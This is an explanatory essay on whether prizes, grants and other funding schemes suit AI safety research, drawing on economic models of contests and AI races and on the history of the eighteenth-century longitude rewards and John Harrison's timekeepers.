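# Innovation prizes and challenges in earlier technology races, and what they imply for funding AI safety research

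## What prize funding is and how safety research is paid for now

An innovation prize is a reward that a funder promises for a result, such as a working machine or the solution to a stated problem, and pays only if somebody delivers it. Florence held a competition for the design of its cathedral dome, and in the eighteenth century the British Parliament offered money for a way of finding longitude at sea. Companies and charities now run prizes too, and in the United States the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 authorized every federal agency to run them. Prizes are still a small part of research spending. *Innovation inducement prizes*, by the economist Heidi Williams, cites a 2009 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole prize sector. American universities alone spent $55 billion on research that year.

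AI safety research aims to make AI systems dependable and keep them under human control. Most of its money comes from funders who choose people and plans, then pay for the attempt. Some writers want part of that money awarded as prizes instead. Earlier prizes can inform that idea only if safety problems resemble the problems those prizes addressed. The word "prize" also covers several quite different arrangements.

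### Push funding and pull funding

Push funding is paid before or during the work, as a grant, a salary or a contract that covers costs, while pull funding is paid only for a result. Williams counts patents as pull funding because an inventor earns a monopoly profit only once there is something to sell. Both kinds address the risk that an inventor who relies on the market alone will recover too little to make the work worth doing, since many people can use an idea at once and rivals can often copy it cheaply.

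Moving from push funding, such as grants, to pull funding, such as prizes, means that researchers rather than the funder bear the loss when a project fails. A funder spends grant money whether or not the research works out, but pays a prize only if an entry wins. A grant panel judges a plan and the people behind it, while a prize needs a win condition, the rule that decides whether an entry earns the money. A badly written win condition invites gaming, where entrants meet the rule without achieving what the funder wanted.

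The most familiar pull scheme is the inducement prize, which a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a guide by Challenge Works, a British organisation that runs prizes, describes two forms. A first-past-the-post prize goes to the first entrant to reach a set mark and favours speed. A best-in-class prize goes to the strongest entry at a deadline, which favours quality but takes more judging. In both, entrants pay for their own attempts, even if they narrowly lose. At a 2019 workshop in Washington, summarised in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Philip Brookins of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods asked whether the risk of losing that money might put people off entering, and suggested that funders could reimburse a wider group of participants.

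If the goal is a distance or a speed, measurement can determine the winner. Otherwise a panel decides, and at the same workshop Zorina Khan of Bowdoin College objected to this. Based on her research, she thought that panels and administrators set values with little transparency and no process for correcting their errors, whereas bad products do poorly in a market. She acknowledged that prizes are most effective for activities that markets do not drive.

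A recognition prize rewards work that already exists, with no goal set beforehand. The Nobel Prize is the standard example, and Williams, following earlier economists, calls such awards "blue-sky" prizes. The researchers or their employers bear the risk of failure, because the money arrives only after the work is done, and a committee or a single donor decides what counts as success. In AI safety, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes awards from a fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its developers correct it or switch it off. Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and a further $48,000 in September, and he says the choices reflect one person's judgement. An award that nobody expected cannot have caused the work it rewards, and Harms hopes to make the awards regular, predictable and large so that researchers aim for them.

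An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it. Economists developed the idea for vaccines against diseases of poor countries. In the version Williams describes, sponsors promise a top-up of, say, $15 per treatment for a fixed maximum number of treatments, while the buying country, or a donor on its behalf, pays perhaps $1. The developer gets the top-up only if assessors find that the vaccine meets a technical specification and countries order it. In return, the developer accepts a cap on the later price or licenses the product to other manufacturers. The developer therefore bears the risk that the research fails or that nobody wants the product.

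Some inducement prizes also use that second test. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification in 1993, but most of the payment depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. The winning model was expensive, sales fell short, and according to Williams the company never received the prize. The utilities had spent little, but they had not got efficient refrigerators into many homes.

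A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each discovery of a certain kind, with no limit on the number of winners. Software companies use bounties to buy reports of security flaws, usually paying more for more severe flaws. Someone who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. The company whose product has the flaw normally both decides whether a report qualifies and pays for it.

Finally, a challenge with staged payments mixes push and pull. The funder pays the teams that pass each stage, often to cover the costs of the next one, and keeps the largest sum for the end. Funder and entrants share the cost of failure, and judges assess the teams at every stage. A contest that narrows the field in rounds but pays only at the end does not share the cost in this way. The AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*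 (2026) describes one such contest, in which experts cut more than 180 submissions to ten semifinalists and then five finalists, before awarding $1 million to each of two winners instead of the one originally planned.

A funding programme's name is a poor guide to whether it offers prizes or grants. In 2016 the MacArthur Foundation ran a competition called 100&Change for a single award of $100 million. Applicants submitted proposals, not finished work, and the winners received money to carry out theirs, so the award was a competitive grant. The "Challenge Fund" described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* is also a grant programme. The institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, chooses projects in advance and pays up to £200,000 for each.

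### What safety research covers

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Evaluation measures what a system can do and how it behaves under pressure. It includes red-teaming, in which people try, with permission, to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the weakness. Security aims to protect AI systems from theft and manipulation, and to protect everyone else from people who misuse them. A smaller branch develops ways to check how many chips a developer has run, and for what, so that parties to an agreement can tell whether the others are keeping it. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals backed by about $10 million, lists agreement verification among the roles that countries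 other than the United States and China could take.

Much of this work relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring AI systems' answers, so that the systems can be ranked. Careful organisers also keep a held-out test, a set of tasks hidden from entrants so that they cannot tune their systems to it. A benchmark looks like a ready-made win condition, which is largely why it appeals to people who want to fund safety through prizes.

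RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a non-profit that wants to build safety guarantees into AI systems from the start. Its founders accept that testing, benchmarking and red-teaming are crucial for finding failures, but point out that these methods cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent. The founders have an interest in saying this because they are raising support for the alternative, but their reasoning is sound, since a perfect score on a set of tasks does not show what the system will do outside them.

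### The Alignment Project as the grant comparison

One large grant programme in this field, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and took applications until 10 September. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in thirteen. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

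The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a selection process that took place entirely before the research began. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which assessors judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from the programme. A panel independent of the sponsors scored the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria.

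The institute pays its grants monthly in arrears, once the team has filed reports against agreed milestones. It makes advance payments only in exceptional cases, so a team needs some cash of its own for the first weeks. This is still push funding, because the institute pays for reported work. A project that runs as planned but discovers nothing useful should cost its researchers little, since the funders bear the loss.

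One of those funders, OpenAI, contributed £5.6 million to research that concerns its own products. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports the company's statement that the money does not influence how the programme selects projects. Such an assurance would matter less for a prize decided by a mechanical test, although the sponsors would still choose the test.

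The programme has not had a second round. Ministers promised one for summer 2026 when they announced the awards on 20 February, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By mid-August, the AI Security Institute had updated the notice on *The Alignment Project* to state that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

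Private push funding has meanwhile grown well past this scale. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a single award to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, that is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The conditions on $52 million of the grant concern hiring and the need for computing power, not findings. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same funder supports Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, with a $36 million grant. Stan also relays a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, an interested party, that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list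 their shares. By comparison, Harms has given out only $75,000 in recognition prizes.

### Four features to look for in a past prize

A comparison between a past prize and a safety problem holds only if the two share certain features. People who run prizes have listed criteria for deciding when to use one, and speakers at the National Academies workshop presented two such lists. Nesta, the British innovation charity from which Challenge Works grew, asks whether there is a clear goal, whether new innovators would help, whether a prize would motivate them, whether it would speed progress, and whether the solutions could survive commercially afterwards. The European Commission looks for a topic that is easy to communicate, achievable in reasonable time, open to many approaches, and verifiable against objective standards.

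Nesta's question about speeding progress concerns additionality, the work a prize causes that would not have been done without it. A funder can only guess at this beforehand. Williams calls the evidence on it very small, and Challenge Works largely agrees, though it has good reason to be optimistic about prizes. The features of the problem are easier to inspect, and four of them recur through the history of prizes.

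**A prize needs a checkable goal.** Someone must be able to tell, at reasonable cost and without much argument, whether an entry has succeeded. Safety research projects vary in how well they meet this condition, as the Alignment Project's portfolio shows. One funded team, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test whether a change to a standard model component makes training converge faster. Timing the training on a fixed task could nearly settle that. The team also hopes to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions", which have no agreed measure. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues aim to develop a more systematic framework for balancing capability and safety. The framework may be valuable, but it is hard to imagine what result would win a prize.

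A funder that already knows who is likely to solve a problem can pay them directly. A prize is useful when the solution might come from someone a panel would overlook. The Alignment Project drew varied applicants, and the winning fields ranged from mathematics to cognitive science. This suggests that funders do not know where progress will come from, though it does not show that the panel overlooked anyone good.

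**Entrants must be able to bear the cost.** Neither list names this requirement, perhaps because prize organisers mostly meet people who could afford to enter. A graduate student with an idea for a proof can work for months on the chance of a reward, but a team that must rent thousands of chips to test its idea needs an investor, an employer or staged payments to fund the work. Alignment Project grants can cover salaries and computing credits, and Resolution intends to spend heavily on both.

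**Someone has to adopt the result.** The refrigerator met its specification but still failed this test. The European Commission had a milder version of this problem. Its early prizes, which officials designed from the top down, led to less commercial use than it had expected. The most likely users of safety research are the few companies that train the most capable models. A method that slows their systems down or raises their costs could win a charity's prize and still go unused, unless the law, customers or their own fear of an accident give them a reason to adopt it.

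## When theory says a prize beats a grant

Economists who compare prizes with grants usually start by asking who knows what the research will cost and what its result will be worth. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, used this question to compare patents, prizes and research contracts, which here include grants. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of the question.

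### Who knows the cost and the value

Under Wright's argument, a prize or a contract is better than a patent if the funder and the researchers both know the costs and benefits. A patent holder charges more than the product costs to make, so some people who would have paid that cost go without the product. Williams compares the mark-up to a heavy tax on one group of customers. General taxation usually does less damage because it spreads the burden more widely.

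Patents look better than prizes when researchers know more than the funder and the funder must set its terms before learning what they know. A firm hoping for a patent risks its own money, so it has a reason to drop bad projects. A prize funder has to choose the goal and the sum in advance, and may get either wrong.

Patents do little for most safety research, though. A demonstration that a common training method makes models deceptive could be worth a great deal to the public, but the researcher behind it would have nothing obvious to sell. In practice, funders choose between a prize and a grant, and the better choice depends on what they know about the goal and the people who might reach it.

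Gallini and Scotchmer start with a simple case in which only one team is qualified. If the prize equals the result's value to society, the team gains from an attempt exactly when society does. Suppose a result would be worth $30 million, and an attempt costs $10 million and succeeds 40% of the time. The attempt is worth making because it produces $12 million of value on average, and the team would make it for a $30 million prize. The team would not make it for a $20 million prize, because it would expect only $8 million back. A $60 million prize would be too large, because even a team with a 20% chance of success would expect $12 million from it and make the attempt, which would produce only $6 million of value on average.

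To set the right prize amount, a funder needs a reasonable estimate of what success is worth. Health economists can make that estimate for a vaccine by counting the illness it would prevent. Estimating the value of a better theory of how AI models come to pursue goals is much harder.

A prize's conditions matter as much as the money. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, and nobody claimed it. Thomas Kalil, whom Williams cites, blames the number of requirements. The test had to be 99% accurate and cost under 25 cents, and a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training had to be able to read it. Nobody knows whether a larger prize would have produced such a test.

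When several teams are qualified, the funder also wants the one with the lowest costs to do the work, and a prize offered to all on the same terms cannot guarantee that. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that the funder should offer a menu combining fixed payments with prizes, so that each team's choice reveals how efficient it is. They also describe a case where one team could do the work cheaply but doubts its value, while a rival is confident of the value but has high costs. Neither enters, although a funder who knew what both teams know would want the cheaper one to go ahead.

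Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, argue that a prize suits a buyer who can specify a need but does not know which technology will meet it. The Wolfskehl prize for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clear example, since mathematicians could check a proof without knowing beforehand what it would look like. A precise conjecture in alignment theory could also qualify, but "Explain why models deceive their users" could not, because nobody has said what a complete explanation would contain. Williams finds wide agreement that, for this reason, prizes cannot usually support basic research.

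A funder may also be unable to see how hard a team is working. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, notes that a prize gives researchers a strong incentive to work hard even when nobody can observe their effort, whereas a grant may pay them regardless of what they produce. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that grant holders still have a reason to work because their next grant depends on what they did with the last one. For an established researcher, a series of grants therefore works rather like a series of prizes. The incentive is weaker for someone who does not expect to apply again, or under a programme that may never have a second round, such as Britain's Alignment Project.

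Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, consider a buyer who cannot verify an innovator's effort and must also get the resulting idea put into use. In their model, the buyer does best by relying mainly on a follow-on contract, favouring the innovator for it if the idea proves valuable enough, and using a cash prize only as a supplement. An AI company could similarly promise the inventor of a useful safety method the paid job of building it into the company's systems. Unlike a payment from a charity, this would also provide for the method's adoption.

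### How spending changes with the number of entrants

Economists use a simple model called a lottery contest to study spending by rival teams. Each team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a team that spends a fifth of the total wins one time in five. In this model, the teams are equally able, care only about their average return and can afford whatever they choose to spend, and one of them always wins.

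Let V be the prize, x one team's spending and Y the combined spending of its rivals. The team expects to gain Vx/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)² dollars, and the team stops adding money when that figure falls to one. If all n teams are alike, the rivals spend (n − 1)x between them, so V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1. Solving for x gives each team's spending:

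x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together the teams spend V(n − 1)/n, and each expects to gain V/n² after costs. For a $10 million prize the figures are:

| Teams | Each team spends | All teams spend | Each team's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5m | $5m | $2.5m |
| 5 | $1.6m | $8m | $0.4m |
| 10 | $0.9m | $9m | $0.1m |

Total effort rises with the number of entrants while each team's effort falls, so more entrants are not always better. If a serious attempt needs $2 million of computing time, two teams with $2.5 million each can both make one, but none of ten teams with $0.9 million each can, even though they spend more in total. A mathematical problem that one person could solve with a few months' thought has no such threshold, so the funder may want ten people thinking about it separately.

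The waste from duplication depends on how different the attempts are. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success. Two independent attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. But if all ten teams try the same idea, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance stays at 30% and nine of the attempts add nothing. Ernst Berndt and his colleagues, whom Williams cites, argue that funders should weigh this waste against the chance of a quicker or better result. A grant panel has some advantage here because it can compare proposals and pick different approaches.

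### Secrecy, cash and the promise to pay

Rivals for a prize have a reason to hide what they learn. Williams cites several works arguing that grants encourage more sharing and publication than prizes. Secrecy is especially harmful in safety research, where one team's failed method or newly discovered weakness could be immediately useful to everyone else.

A funder can set rules about who owns the winning result. Of the 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, 14 required the winner to license the technology, four required the winner to hand over the rights, and three, all run by the American defence research agency DARPA, required neither. Such rules cover only the winner's work, so the losers may learn a good deal about what does not work and never publish it.

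A prize can keep out good teams that lack money. In the two-team contest above, each team has an expected gain of $2.5 million, but half the time it loses the $2.5 million it spent. Williams reports Paula Stephan's argument that academics may be able to complete work for a prize only if it complements research that is already funded, or if they find partners in industry. The best-financed team may then win instead of the ablest. Brennan and colleagues recommend that the funder take on a larger share of the risk as the risk grows, by covering costs in advance or committing to a payment.

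Teams have to believe that the funder will pay the prize in full. Suppose a team spends $4 million to win a $10 million prize, and the funder then finds a reason to pay only $1 million. The team can't get its $4 million back, so it may as well accept. A team that foresees this won't enter. Gallini and Scotchmer observe that funders can easily invent reasons to withhold a prize. According to the wiki page *Prizes vs Patents*, the economist Michael Kremer says Wright also argued that an authority awarding prizes might be tempted to offer too little.

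The funder can reduce the temptation by placing the money with a third party, signing a binding contract or using a mechanical test to decide the award. All of these restrict the funder's discretion, but judges need discretion to reject an entry that games the rules.

### When gaming pays

In a hypothetical contest for a safety method, an entrant can do honest work or try to game the test, perhaps by tuning a system to the expected questions. Honest work costs $4 million and passes 30% of the time. Gaming costs $0.5 million and passes 20% of the time. With a $10 million prize, honest work brings in $3 million on average, for a net loss of $1 million, while gaming brings in $2 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million.

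| Prize | Gaming passes | Expected gain from honest work | Expected gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 20% of the time | −$1m | +$1.5m |
| $20m | 20% of the time | +$2m | +$3.5m |
| $20m | 2% of the time | +$2m | −$0.1m |

Doubling the prize makes honest work profitable, but gaming remains the better choice. If the funder changed only the prize, it would have to offer more than $35 million to make honest work the better choice. If gaming passed as often as honest work, no prize would be large enough.

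Better judging is cheaper than a larger prize. With a $20 million prize, honest work becomes more profitable than gaming once gaming passes less than 12.5% of the time. But some entrants cannot do the honest work, and they still profit from gaming until its pass rate falls below 2.5%. The 2% rate in the last row would keep them out too. Stricter judging would not be enough with a $10 million prize, because honest work would still lose money and nobody would enter. It can also backfire if it rejects good entries, since even with a $20 million prize, honest work loses money when its own pass rate drops below 20%.

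In this example an entrant either games the test or does the job. More often, people divide their time among several parts of a job, only some of which can be measured. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when the parts compete for a worker's attention, stronger rewards for the measured part draw effort away from the rest. A well-known example is a school that pays teachers by test scores and gets less teaching of anything the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage can be better, even though it doesn't reward any particular part of the job.

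This is one of the better arguments for grants in safety research. A prize for the lowest rate of harmful answers would reward a team for lowering that rate, but not for finding out why the harmful answers occurred or noticing a new kind of failure the test did not cover. A salaried researcher loses nothing by spending a month on either. A prize is less risky when the measured result is nearly everything the funder wants, as with a proof, or when part of the payment depends on later use, as it did for the efficient refrigerator.

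### Why paying the first to arrive can make a race more dangerous

A team in a hurry may skip checks that slow it down, and deaths in early air races make that worry understandable. Several researchers have modelled this danger for AI, but the "prize" in their models is mostly the market value of being first, which exists whether or not a sponsor offers money. A sponsor's prize could add to that value or reward something else.

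*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

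Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) if that figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If enmity e falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, two teams choose full safety.

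In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when the two fierce rivals know their own capabilities or each other's.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a sponsor, but it is easy to add one. Without a sponsor, the two milder rivals, with e = 0.5, are fully safe. If a sponsor offers the winner a bonus b, payable only if its AI works, the same calculation gives s = μ(1 + b)/(n(e + b)). A bonus worth as much as the AI itself (b = 1) lowers safety to two-thirds, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to one in three. Although the sponsor never pays for a disaster, the bonus gives each team more to lose if its rival wins, so both take more risk.

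Paying for the precautions themselves has the opposite effect. If the sponsor pays each of the two fierce rivals in the earlier example in proportion to its safety, whoever wins, up to 0.2 for full safety, they choose s = 0.7 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 30%. In practice, though, the sponsor has to measure safety, which brings back the gaming problem. The full payment to each team is also a fifth of the value of a successful AI, which few charities could afford if the winner stood to lead a large industry.

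*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast three labs develop AI when each devotes a fixed 5% of its computing to safety and chooses how much of the rest to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

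Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, while keeping the whole benefit of finishing sooner. In Gan's main example, a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly danger rate, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If all three labs moved at a common pace, a reduction of 0.25 points would justify the delay. Competition for leadership accounts for 7.5 points of the racing lab's figure. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

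Gan assumed several of these numbers. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. The gap between racing and coordination narrows when the assumed danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The model supports the claim that a valuable lead makes labs hurry, but it can't show how much.

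Gan also warns about subsidising safety alone. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs put 75% of their computing into capability research. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas under a common rule the same safety share would bring it to 4%. If the labs instead published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace, although Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete.

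*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with sanctions. Pairs of developers race over many rounds, and over time developers copy whichever strategy has earned more. Precautions reduce a safe developer's payoff each round, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that loss and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The disaster doesn't harm the rival, unlike those in the other two models.

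Whether the race needs outside intervention depends on how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions and on the risk of disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the final benefit is large, unsafe behaviour spreads even though safety would be better for the group when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Under the model's assumptions, everyone is better off moving fast when the risk is below that range.

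Safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but this also slows their own work somewhat. Sanctions strong enough to halt the rival make safety prevail throughout the troublesome range if the final benefit is large enough. However, sanctions hold back useful work when applied where the risk is low. Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this drawback and, in several scenarios, lead to both safe choices and faster development.

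Those rewards are help, such as knowledge or staff, that safe developers can receive from one another during the race. A cash prize at the finish works differently. A sponsor who wanted a similar effect would do better to give computing time or engineers to developers who had already shown they were taking precautions, which is closer to a grant with conditions than to a prize.

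## The longitude rewards and the vaccine purchase commitment

In 1714 the British Parliament promised a reward for a way of finding longitude, a ship's position east or west, to a stated accuracy at sea. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised to subsidise a vaccine for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, with the subsidy depending on how many doses the countries bought. Specialists say that nobody officially won the longitude rewards, which people who favour prizes have long treated as the model.

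### What Parliament promised

Sailors in 1714 could work out their latitude from the height of the sun or a star. Longitude was harder because it depends on time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator whose noon comes an hour after noon in London is 15 degrees west of London. The sun gives the local time, but the navigator also has to know the time in London at that moment.

The 1714 Act offered more money for greater accuracy, according to the extract transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors*. Each degree of error in longitude corresponds to four minutes on a clock.

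| Largest error allowed | Distance | Clock error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 60 geographical miles | 4 min | £10,000 |
| ⅔ degree | 40 geographical miles | 2 min 40 s | £15,000 |
| ½ degree | 30 geographical miles | 2 min | £20,000 |

The top reward was worth more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Book spotlight* (2025). To earn it, a method had to pass a trial on a voyage to the West Indies and prove "practicable and useful at sea", a phrase from the Act quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards*. Accuracy could be measured, but commissioners had to interpret that phrase. Parliament appointed more than twenty of them, including naval officials and the Astronomer Royal, and let them spend up to £2,000 on experiments.

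The longitude commissioners saw few proposals worth judging in their first 23 years. The Works in Progress essay *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) reports that they individually rejected over a hundred poor proposals before first meeting as a group in 1737. Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had already offered longitude prizes without success. Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* explains that the commissioners began to meet at least once a year only in 1760, and from then on people increasingly called them the Board of Longitude.

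### Harrison's timekeepers

The commissioners met in 1737 because of a clock made by John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. In the 1720s he had built clocks that kept time to within one second a month, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. Those clocks worked only when stationary, so he set out to make a portable one that stayed within three seconds a day. Over a six-week voyage, that adds up to about two minutes, the largest error allowed for the full £20,000 reward.

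Harrison built his first sea clock, H1, before the commissioners had paid him anything. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* recounts that Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and a commissioner, advised him to look for money elsewhere first, and that he found some. In 1736 he took H1 to Lisbon and back on naval ships. Near home, he correctly told the officers that the headland they had taken for the Start was the Lizard, which meant the ship was 60 miles off course.

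In June 1737 the commissioners agreed to pay Harrison £500, half of it in advance, to build a better clock. This was push funding inside a prize scheme, and it continued for decades. H2 had a fundamental flaw and never went to sea. Harrison then worked on H3 for 19 years and struggled to make it accurate enough. In the early 1750s he ordered a watch with a radically new type of balance, the swinging part that regulates a watch's speed. It worked well, so he used the idea in H4, which looked like a large pocket watch and ticked five times a second. If the commissioners had paid only for success, Harrison would have had to pay for H2 and H3 himself or find another backer.

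By January 1765 the navy's treasurer had paid £8,500 for longitude experiments, including several payments to Harrison, according to an account held by Royal Museums Greenwich.

### The moon as a clock

Meanwhile, astronomers were developing a rival method. The moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so a navigator could measure the angle between the moon and a known star, look up the Greenwich time at which that angle should occur, and compare it with local time. The measurements and tables had to be extremely accurate. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the moon's position changes the calculated time by nearly two minutes, which is almost the entire error allowed for the top reward.

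The method relied on the work of several people. Oikofuge's *Two books about longitude*, a blog post, lists John Flamsteed's star catalogue of 1725, a quadrant that John Hadley and Thomas Godfrey invented independently in 1731, and the tables of the moon's motion that the mathematician Tobias Mayer published in 1752. Nevil Maskelyne, who later became Astronomer Royal, tested Mayer's tables on a voyage to St Helena. From 1766 he published the *Nautical Almanac*, which gave navigators the moon's future positions and saved them a great deal of calculation. Supporters of the method pointed out that the moon, unlike a clock, could not break down, and the method was also cheaper than a clock.

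### One working watch, or a method?

Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica on a trial that began in 1761. He used it to predict when the ship would reach Madeira, and the captain was so impressed that he asked to buy the next one. The commissioners still ruled the trial insufficient and asked for another. The minutes of that decision, transcribed by Cambridge Digital Library, show that they also granted Harrison £2,500 because the watch was already "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public".

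William Harrison sailed again in March 1764, this time to Barbados. Maskelyne had gone ahead to find the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons, so that the judges could check the watch against it. H4 was wrong by 39.2 seconds, according to *Longitude found*, an older version of the museum's account. That was about a third of the error the Act allowed for the top reward.

The Board accepted the result in February 1765 but did not recommend paying the £20,000. It proposed paying £10,000 once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the other £10,000, less earlier payments, once other makers had produced equally good timekeepers. Parliament wrote these terms into a new Act that May. An undated version of the terms in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* also required Harrison to hand over his timekeepers for public use.

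The Harrisons thought they had already earned the full reward and that the commissioners had changed the rules afterwards. Viscount Barrington, a commissioner and the treasurer of the navy, had to defend the Board before a sceptical House of Commons. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, he explained that the Board did not doubt the trial, but needed to understand more clearly how H4 worked and whether anyone could reproduce it.

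Both sides had a reasonable argument. The 1714 Act offered its reward for a "method", and a single watch that only its maker could build would not have stopped the navy's ships from running aground. But Harrison could not have known from the accuracy limits that other people would have to make copies, and he had been working on sea clocks for more than thirty years when the Board stated this requirement. Parliament could have avoided the dispute by requiring a timekeeper built by a second maker from the start. A sponsor of AI safety prizes faces the same choice if a technique works on one model when its inventor applies it. If the sponsor wants a technique that other teams can use, it should require another team to reproduce the result before awarding the prize.

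Harrison finished explaining the watch, under oath, on 22 August 1765. He complained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* that he had not expected the Board to then take it from him. Maskelyne tested the watch at Greenwich for ten months from May 1766, and it performed badly. Harrison disputed the published results. The Board also wanted two more timekeepers. *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century* (Gould, 1995) describes Harrison's next watch, H5, and a copy of H4 by the watchmaker Larcum Kendall.

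Harrison eventually appealed to King George III. In 1773 Parliament voted him "a further reward" for the timekeeper and for disclosing its principles (*An Act for granting to His Majesty a certain sum of money*). The amount is usually given as £8,750. *Longitude prize*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives that figure and a total of £23,065 over 36 years, which is more than the top reward because it includes money for development.

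### Why the lists name a winner

AI Impacts (2022), a research project that compiled a dataset of inducement prizes, records the longitude prize as "Awarded" and Harrison as the winner. Its researchers spent ten to twelve hours on the dataset, and its summary table allows one outcome and one name per prize. The table also dates the prize from 1714 to 1735, which ends it 26 years before H4's first sea trial.

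Specialists say that nobody officially won, because the Board never awarded the full sum and Harrison's last payment came from a separate vote in Parliament. Still, Harrison met the strictest accuracy limit and became rich from public money, though he was not paid through the procedure that the 1714 Act laid down.

In the popular account, which Dava Sobel's book *Longitude* (1995) did much to spread, Harrison was a lone genius whom jealous astronomers cheated. According to AIP, a 2025 history by Alexi Baker and four colleagues pays more attention to the judges, who had to pick out credible proposals from many failures and frauds. The Board's minutes show more than two decades of open collaboration with Harrison before the quarrel. They are less reliable on the quarrel itself, because many of the minutes from 1765 onwards are based on notes by Maskelyne, who was a party to it.

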